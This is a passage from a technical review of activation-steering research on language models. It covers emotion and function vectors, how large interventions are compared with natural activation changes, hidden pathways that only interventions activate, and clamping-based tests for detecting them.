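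Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found what looks like a sudden switch in GPT-2. Jeong steered aggressive text towards calm by adding a steering vector at every layer. Between strengths 0.01 and 0.02, an emotion classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041. Jeong calls this a flip point, but tested no strengths in between and used greedy decoding, so the underlying change may have been gradual.

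The study also used perplexity to track text quality. When a Gemma 3 model's output became repetitive, perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6, because repetition is easy to predict. Lower perplexity alone therefore does not show that steered text is better.

Strong steering towards anger can make a model's text incoherent instead of producing a new action. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), moving activations towards joy kept the text fluent, while moving them towards anger produced garbled profanity.

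### Emotion concepts and feelings

Anthropic states that none of these results show whether language models feel anything. A dose-response curve could not show this, since a vector for talking like a pirate could produce a similar curve. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, such as a character's emotions when the model writes a story. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity representing the assistant's mood, although the model can still use emotion representations from earlier tokens.

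Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the study found representations of emotion concepts, not emotions. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, but they think Claude's vectors only influence what the model writes. The steering experiments measured outputs, so they did not test whether attention changed. Goldenberg and Gross want evidence of a sustained change across several processes. The Mythos Preview results come closer to this because emotion vectors changed how often the model deliberated before acting, although that deliberation is itself generated text.

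A model could also learn how fear, anger and joy relate to one another from human writing, without having emotions of its own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that steering would still work in that case, because the model uses these concepts to predict text. Better evidence of emotions would be structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances, and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain. The "desperate" vector became active when Claude was running out of tokens during a long coding session, but a model could learn that association from stories about people running out of time.

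## Function vectors tested at the size of natural changes

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares the size of interventions with the changes that ordinary text produces in two simple language tasks, which the emotion experiments did not do. It tests whether a vector that restores a task recreates the activation the model reaches when its prompt demonstrates the task properly. In both tasks, the vectors that worked were tens of times longer than the natural change, and shortening them to natural size removed almost all their effect.

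### Function vectors

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", a model will usually complete "house →" with "casa". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about such a task. They shuffled the outputs in each prompt, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". They then ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replacing one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised this probability most.

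The function vector for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, is the sum of ten attention heads' outputs. Adding it at the last prompt token, about a third of the way through the network, raised average accuracy over six tasks from 39% to 91% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples.

A contrastive steering vector is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt, so a strength of α = 1 corresponds to the gap between them. A function vector is not such a difference, so a researcher has to measure that gap separately.

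### The two tasks

Shih and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B on translating English words into Spanish. Every prompt contained ten examples and a query. They used one set of prompts to choose block 7 of 28 and a strength of α = 15 for Qwen, and block 8 of 32 and α = 10 for Llama. They then ran the comparison on 64 new prompts per model.

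All the interventions changed only the last token's activation in the shuffled prompt. As a reference, the experimenters replaced that activation with the one from the correct prompt after the chosen block and again after every later block. The other interventions acted once, at the chosen block. One copied in the correct prompt's activation, one added the function vector at full strength, and one added it rescaled to its "natural length", the distance between the correct and shuffled activations for that prompt. The rest added other directions at the function vector's full length.

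The score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a fixed wrong answer from the same task, so a general push towards Spanish words would not raise it by itself. The reference intervention raised the score by an average of 4.4 in Qwen and 2.6 in Llama, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 82 and 14 respectively. Some gain was guaranteed because the last replacement, just before the output, gives the model the next-token prediction it would make on the correct prompt. The table shows each intervention's gain as a share of the reference gain.

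| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector, full length | 54% | 82% |
| Natural change for the same prompt, full length | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change from other prompts, full length | 61% | 9% |
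| Function vector for another task, full length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, full length | 18% | −32% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen (211 units versus 2.7) and 26 times as long in Llama (20 versus 0.78). Steering can't have worked by restoring the activation that the correct prompt produces at that block, because the one-layer replacement restored it exactly and had almost no effect.

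In Llama, only the task's own vector clearly helped. In Qwen, three other directions did about as well, including a vector built for a different task, so much of the effect there may have little to do with the past tense. The random direction gave a smaller gain, so the size of the push was not the only factor. The task, layer and strength also differed between the two models, so these results don't show that Llama models are generally more selective than Qwen models. Each model had only one random direction as a control.

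### A straight line and a weak effect

The vectors may fail at natural length because their effect is proportional to length and too weak to matter at that size, rather than because of a threshold such as the edge of a plateau. In Qwen, 77 times the natural length gives 54.4% of the reference gain, so a proportional effect would give 0.7% at natural length, which matches the measured gain. In Llama, a proportional effect would give 3.2%. The measured gain was 1.7%, with a 95% interval from −0.2% to 3.5% that includes this value.

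The vector lengths also limit what a smooth dose-response curve can show. Dividing the full lengths by the strengths of 15 and 10 gives original vectors about 14 and 2 units long, so even α = 1 is about 5 times the natural change in Qwen and 2.6 times in Llama.

Suppose a sweep in Qwen from α = 1 to α = 15 produced a smooth rise. The natural change has the same length as a push with α = 0.2, which this sweep would not test. The curve might be flat around α = 0.2, in which case a natural-sized push along the vector would do nothing. Or it might continue down in a straight line, in which case the push would produce less than 1% of the difference between the two prompts. Neither possibility supports the idea that the model normally performs the task by moving along this direction at this block. A large push may also work through pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

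### Which change counts as natural

The correct and shuffled prompts have the same words and format, and both call for Spanish answers, so their activations are unsurprisingly close together. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a wider contrast, subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with five correct ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting vectors had an average length of 20.5, almost the same as the push that Shih and colleagues needed. A push of about 20 units is therefore 26 times the natural change measured by the first contrast and about equal to the change measured by the second. The comparison is rough because Nadaf's average covers twelve tasks and several layers.

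With strengths between 0.5 and 5, Nadaf's vectors raised Llama's accuracy on English to Spanish from 56% to 83%, and on the past tense from 50% to 89%. The higher figures are the best results over all strengths and layers, so they don't show whether α = 1 would have been enough.

Natural differences between individual prompts can also be much larger than their average. Braun found that, in the datasets that were hardest to steer, these differences were typically more than four times as long as the steering vector. For those datasets, steering with α = 4 changes an activation by no more than the typical difference within a training pair.

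An intervention's size can be measured by the length of the vector added or relative to how much activations naturally vary. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) measures an activation's position along a task direction in standard deviations of the positions that ordinary prompts produce. By this measure, adding a short vector can still produce an extreme position if activations hardly vary in that direction.

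### A state register that responds to a small edit

Shih and colleagues also found a case in which a natural-sized edit was enough. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B to track a series of moves and output the current state after each one. A state has two visible bits, which depend only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. They used two sets of rules, from the quaternion and dihedral groups in algebra, which update the hidden bit differently.

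At the token where the model had written the hidden bit, they changed the activation but left the text alone. If μ(s) is the average activation in state s, and s′ is the same state with its hidden bit flipped, the edit was

h ← h + P(μ(s′) − μ(s))

where P keeps only the part of the difference inside a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register. The edit has no multiplier, so it is never longer than the average natural difference between the two states.

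They scored items on which the original and edited states lead to different next bits. The model's next bit followed the edited state on 80% of items under the quaternion rules and 91% under the dihedral rules. It did so on only about 2% of items when the edit was made in a random 16-dimensional subspace or in the space outside the register. These controls had the same number of dimensions as the register edit, but they may have been smaller edits, because a random subspace of that size would typically contain only about 7% of the difference's length.

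Changing the next move better tests whether the model computes with the edited bit. Suppose the edit sets the bit to 0, and one move would leave it at 0 while another would flip it to 1. A vector that merely favours the answer 0 would have the same effect after both moves. But the model's answers changed with the move. They matched the result of the actual move more often than the result of the alternative move, by 57 percentage points under one set of rules and 68 under the other.

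When the model wrote its own series of states, the edit also affected its final answer, which followed the edited state in 72% of quaternion runs and 85% of dihedral runs. The original model and a copy trained only on final answers followed the edit about half the time, as expected by chance. The model's use of the register therefore came from training it to write down each state.

A function vector could produce a similar answer in this model through a different internal change. When scaled to eight times its original length, it produced the target bit on 64% of held-out quaternion items. The scaled vector was 2.2 times as long as the register edit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay inside the register. That share is still 13 to 30 times what a random direction would have, so the two edits partly overlap.

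### Tasks spread over layers and tokens

The register is an easy case because the model writes the state at a known token and reads it from there. When a model infers a task from ten examples, the relevant information may reach the last token only in later layers. The heads behind the function vectors were in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, well above the blocks where Shih and colleagues added them. Replacing the activation at block 7 or 8 may therefore fail because those heads still read the shuffled examples afterwards. The function vector may supply the task information earlier than normal and at 10 to 15 times the usual size.

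They also tested whether the model quickly converts the added vector into a lasting representation of the task, by adding the vector at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, across four language tasks, this eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This suggests that the model continues to depend on the added vector, but the subtraction may overcorrect. Hahami and colleagues found that later layers removed part of an injected vector, so subtracting the full vector after that would leave a push in the opposite direction.

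Another test assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels in the prompt, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The steering effect did not switch to the new label, and part of it stayed with the original label, so the vector is not a general signal for "the correct answer".

A natural activation copied at one layer can restore a model's performance on a task if researchers choose the layer for that purpose. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran models on correct examples followed by an unrelated query. They then copied the last token's activation at one middle layer into a prompt with no examples, which preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. In LLaMA 13B, accuracy rose from 1% to 100% on the past tense and from 5% to 78% on English to Spanish.

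These prompts had no shuffled examples that later layers could use, but the copied activation could also override examples of a different task. When the examples showed the past tense and the copied activation came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, LLaMA 7B produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The failures at blocks 7 and 8 therefore may not extend to other layers.

Some task information is also spread across tokens. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that replacing a single activation in Llama 3.2 3B, either at the last example or at the start of the query, never switched the model to another task at any of the 28 layers. But when they replaced the activations at every token of the examples at layer 8, a model whose examples showed word repetition capitalised the word instead in 96% of trials. Most pairs of tasks worked far less well, and replacing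 only the examples' outputs succeeded in an average of 17% of trials over 56 pairs. The single-position failures are compatible with the result of Hendel and colleagues, who used a different position, the token just before the answer.

The spread may also depend on the task. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), representations that can transfer a task become active only at certain key tokens, and they are more widely distributed when the task requires state tracking or several chained steps.

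Shih and colleagues chose their two settings because steering had a strong effect there, so the ratios of 77 and 26 may not be typical. They tested the natural activation only at the last token and at the block where the function vector worked. Repeating the replacement at each later block would show whether the task information arrives there. A sweep that starts at natural length would show whether the function vector's effect grows linearly.

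## Interventions that activate pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can work through parts of the network that ordinary inputs do not activate. Such an intervention shows that researchers can produce a behavior, but not how the model normally produces it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation divergent if it lies outside the distribution that ordinary inputs produce. Adding vectors many times longer than the natural differences between activations is an obvious cause of divergence, but much smaller interventions can cause it too.

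### How an activation leaves the natural distribution

Patching can create a divergent activation even when every value it inserts comes from a natural one. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape in which such combinations never fall outside is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

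They also measured how far three common methods move activations from natural ones. One adds the difference between two average activations, and another replaces an activation with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which part of an activation to swap between two runs so that the model gives a chosen answer. For all three, the intervened activations were further from natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

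Divergence from normal activations is harmless if it does not change what later layers compute. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and Wv = 0, adding v does not change the result. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, an unusually large positive value has the same effect as any other positive value. Whether divergence matters also depends on the researcher's claim. An intervention that works through an unusual pathway can show that a direction can control behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

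### A unit that only the intervention switches on

Divergence becomes a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, which Grant and colleagues define as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention. Their example is a network with three ReLU units whose outputs add up to a score, with a positive score meaning class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the steering vector is the difference between the class averages. Adding this vector to one of the class B activations raises the score from 0 to 0.5, so the network classifies it as A. The entire score comes from the third unit, which outputs zero for all four natural activations.

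This is hard to notice in a sweep. At strength t, the score for that activation is max(0, 1.5t − 1) up to t = 1, so it stays at zero until t = 2/3 and then rises. Moving the same activation straight to one of the natural class A activations uses a unit that class A normally activates, and gives max(0, 0.75t − 0.5), which bends at the same strength. The two curves differ only in steepness, and neither shows which slope is normal. The vector at t = 1 is also at most as long as the average gap between the classes, so an intervention of natural size can activate a hidden pathway.

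Grant and colleagues then move the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The third unit becomes inactive and the score returns to zero, which they take to confirm that divergence caused the effect. The test is less decisive than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two class A activations, and the network does not assign that average to class A either.

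An intervention can also cause a dormant behavioural change, which appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the third unit also contributes to a class C, which wins when a number supplied by the context is large enough. With natural activations, class C never wins unless that number exceeds 1.25, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. If all the test contexts supply numbers below 0.75, the intervention will appear to have no side effects.

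### What a change of slope reveals

Suppose that steering produces

output = α + 3·max(0, α − 4)

and that ordinary inputs never push α above 3. The middle column of the table gives this output, and the last column gives the output if the second term starts at 2 instead of 4.

| α | Extra pathway starts at 4 | Extra pathway starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
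| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 |

In the middle column, the slope changes from 1 to 4 at α = 4. Ordinary inputs never go above 3, so the change comes from a pathway that they never activate. At α = 6, this pathway supplies half of the output. An experimenter who tested only α = 0 and α = 6 would calculate a slope of 2, which is wrong both below and above α = 4.

In the last column, the same change of slope occurs at α = 2. Ordinary inputs between 2 and 3 already activate the extra pathway, so the bend is not evidence of abnormal behavior. The curves have the same shape, so telling the two cases apart requires a separate measurement of the natural range.

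That measurement has to account for where each activation starts. If a prompt's activation is already at 2.5 along the direction, a push of 1.5 brings it to the threshold at 4, while a prompt that starts at 0 needs a push of 4. Averaging over prompts at each added strength would blur the corner, so it helps to plot the output against the final position along the direction as well as against the added strength.

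### Straight lines through unused pathways

A hidden pathway need not produce a bend at all. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and on ordinary inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the first two terms cancel. One input gives the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. Changing only h₂ in the first activation from 1 to 3 also gives −1, exactly as if the whole input had changed. At intermediate values the output is 2 − h₂, a straight line. Yet the answer comes from breaking a cancellation that holds on every ordinary input, and not from h₃ and h₄, which normally determine the output. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

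Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a related illusion that affects learned directions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. In their example, a network sets h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. This means h₁ carries information about the input but does not affect the output, while h₂ can affect the output but is zero for every input. If a researcher takes the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally and patches in its value from another input x′, this adds half of x′ − x to each unit, so the output changes by x′ − x. Patching h₃, the pathway the network uses, has the same effect, and both effects grow linearly if the researcher makes the change gradually.

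They check this by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patching again. In this example, only h₂ remains, and it is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. If the model normally used the pathway, most of the effect would remain.

### Keeping interventions near natural activations

DAS rewards a direction for producing the right answer, so it can easily select one that works through a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for divergence. For each intervention, they average natural activations from inputs that have the values the intervention should produce. If h′ is the activation after the intervention and n is this average, the penalty is

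½·|h′ − n|² − ½·(cosine similarity between h′ and n).

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. Another experiment used small classifiers trained on artificial activations with ten classes and two known features. Training with only a version of the penalty cut divergence along the two features from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions transferred better to classes outside the training set.

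Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar classes. The runs used three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of this relationship.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a low-dimensional surface to natural activations and steers along it instead of in a straight line. If the activations lay on a circle, a straight line between opposite points would pass through the empty centre, while a path around the circle would stay among natural activations.

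Both remedies assume that activations are safer when they are close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence from natural activations lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it. To test how well distance from natural activations identifies the harmful cases, researchers need a model whose hidden pathways are already known.

### Planted pathways in four language models

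Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such models by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, and Qwen 2.5 7B. One task was to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was to match a verb to its subject. Each added unit computes

max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later feed-forward layer and u is a direction. The threshold b lies slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. This is the same kind of term as the extra pathway in the worked example. The units stay silent on all the prompts, so the model's answers do not change until an intervention activates them.

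Liu and Chen could switch off the added pathways after each intervention. They counted a successful intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if switching off these pathways reversed its answer. They tested about 1.4 million interventions, including full patches, differences of averages at strengths up to 5, and DAS.

They scored each detection method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

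On the gender task, two measures of distance from natural activations at the intervention site did worse than chance at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. One was the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other was the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby ones. The scores were this low because wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

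Reversing the score would not give a reliable detector either, because the same measures were near or slightly above chance for verb agreement in the two Pythia models. A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations vary in each direction, ranged from 0.32 to 0.73 on the gender task.

The nearest-neighbour and flat-surface distances were better at identifying interventions where the pathway supplied more than half of the decision. Their AUROCs for this were between 0.53 and 0.80 across all interventions on the gender task, including failures. Distance can therefore give some warning that an intervention depends on a hidden pathway, but it is a poor guide to which successes are genuine.

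### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own detector examines what happens after the intervention. For each later feed-forward neuron, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention, and move any neuron that goes beyond its range back to the nearest limit. The suspicion score is

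(logit difference before clamping − logit difference after clamping) / typical natural logit difference

with negative results set to zero. If clamping lowers the logit difference from 5 to 2 and the typical natural value is 3, the score is 1.

In the worked example with a threshold of 4, the extra unit's natural value is always zero. Clamping it to zero lowers the output at α = 6 from 12 to 6 and removes the bend. With a threshold of 2, the unit naturally ranges from 0 to 1 but reaches 4 at α = 6, so clamping it to 1 lowers the output from 18 to 9. Range clamping therefore also flags a pathway that the model normally uses if the intervention pushes it beyond its natural range.

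The method worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 1.00 in all four models. Liu and Chen regard these cases as a sanity check, because the detector tests for exactly this kind of activity.

A harder version spread the pathway's effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only their combination was unnatural. Clamping would leave every neuron unchanged, but if each added 0.05 to the logit difference, together they would add 6.4. In the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. In GPT-2, it was 0.54 on the gender task but 0.94 on verb agreement.

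Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping reveals some unusual combinations. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen. For gender, however, the AUROC was still only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so no method reliably detected this kind of pathway.

Clamping can also miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position, because the test covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token. Later layers may compensate for the clamped neurons or be disrupted by them, which distorts the estimate.

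### Searches that exploit hidden pathways

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that took neurons outside their range, and the search usually found these pathways. On the gender task, the pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of the search's successes. Even a direction learned before the pathways were planted often activated them when scaled by factors between 0.2 and 4, and they then supplied most of the decision in 31% to 77% of successes.

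The figures depend on how powerful the planted pathways were, so they don't show how often a search would find natural ones. On verb agreement, the share for DAS trained with the pathways present ranged from 0.2% to 76%.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activations in later layers cut the share of gender-task successes dominated by planted pathways from almost all to under 5%. The penalty did not help when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry gender. Successes became less frequent, but at least 92% of them still depended on planted pathways.

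In unmodified models, range clamping flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of ordinary patches, differences of averages and DAS, except for DAS in Qwen when it was restricted to avoid the most obvious directions. With only one of the main directions of variation excluded, the test flagged 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement. In these cases, the intervention pushed normally active neurons beyond their range rather than activating silent ones, and Liu and Chen can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong. The same test caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when planted pathways took neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore weak evidence against unnatural combinations of activations that are each within range.

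A simpler comparison is to copy the entire activation from the other run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A learned part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. On movie reviews in a small Qwen 2.5 model, a DAS direction in the final activation had 3.0 times the effect of copying all of it, so the rest must have about −2.0 times the effect of the full copy.

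Such an excess does not prove that a hidden pathway exists, because ordinary parts of an activation can have opposite effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead of maximising the probability of the answer. DAS also had effects at places inside the network where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, which is a stronger warning sign. These effects were mostly small and ran largely through attention, which Liu and Chen's clamping test does not cover.

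### A comparison with natural variation

Few steering studies measure how far their interventions move activations compared with natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) does so for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers asked the model to rate its confidence in an answer it had already given, and built a steering vector from high-confidence and low-confidence trials. Adding the vector at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, but adding it one token later did not. At strengths 2 and 5, the size of the added vector was 6% and 15% of the residual-stream norm.

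The table compares each steered activation with the original, and natural activations from different trials with one another, at layer 25. The natural range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Position and strength | Cosine similarity after steering | Natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Line break, 2 | 0.999 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Line break, 5 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Next token, 2 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.997–1.000 |
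| Next token, 5 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.997–1.000 |

Kumaran and colleagues write that all the similarities exceed 0.99 and are well within the natural range. At strength 2 they are, but at strength 5 some fall outside that range. The lowest similarity at the line break, 0.992, corresponds to an angle of about 7.3°, twice the 3.6° at the edge of the natural range. Activation lengths stayed within their natural range at both strengths.

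An intervention at strength 2 also changed the stated confidence, so the main result does not depend on strength 5. Replacing the activation at the line break with the one from another trial also moved the stated confidence toward that trial's confidence. Intervening at the next token had no effect, despite similar changes in angle and length, which is evidence against general disruption. It does not rule out a hidden pathway that starts only at the line break.

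Cosine similarity and length also don't fully measure how normal an activation is, because neither accounts for how much natural activations vary along the direction of the intervention. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, subtracting one feature, subtracting three features at once and adding random vectors all changed cosine similarity and length by about the same amounts. But placeholder text replaced the content in 7 of 72 replies with three features subtracted, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random vectors added.

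### When a bend is evidence of a changed mechanism

A bend beyond the natural range is a reason to suspect a new pathway, but normalisation and the loss of reliability that Xu and colleagues describe can also bend curves there. A gradual bend could still come from a hidden pathway. The units that Liu and Chen planted have slightly different thresholds, so their combined effect would build up over a range of strengths. A bend within the natural range does not imply an abnormal mechanism, since ordinary inputs can cross the edge of a plateau.

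Recording later neurons throughout the sweep gives more direct evidence. If some neurons leave their natural range where the slope changes, and clamping them restores the earlier slope, the bend probably depends on activity that ordinary inputs don't produce. In the worked example, clamping the extra unit restores a slope of 1 beyond α = 4. Neurons that merely become active at the bend are weaker evidence, because an intervention can activate many neurons that don't affect the answer.

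A curve without a bend is evidence against a pathway that switches on along the tested direction, at least for the strengths and prompts tested. This evidence is strongest when the sweep starts within the natural range and continues well past it, with closely spaced strengths and a readout that does not saturate. It does not rule out a broken cancellation, which can produce a straight line, or a dormant change that needs another context to take effect. Patching in a complete natural activation at the same place can help expose a broken cancellation, and repeating the sweep in varied contexts can help expose a dormant change.
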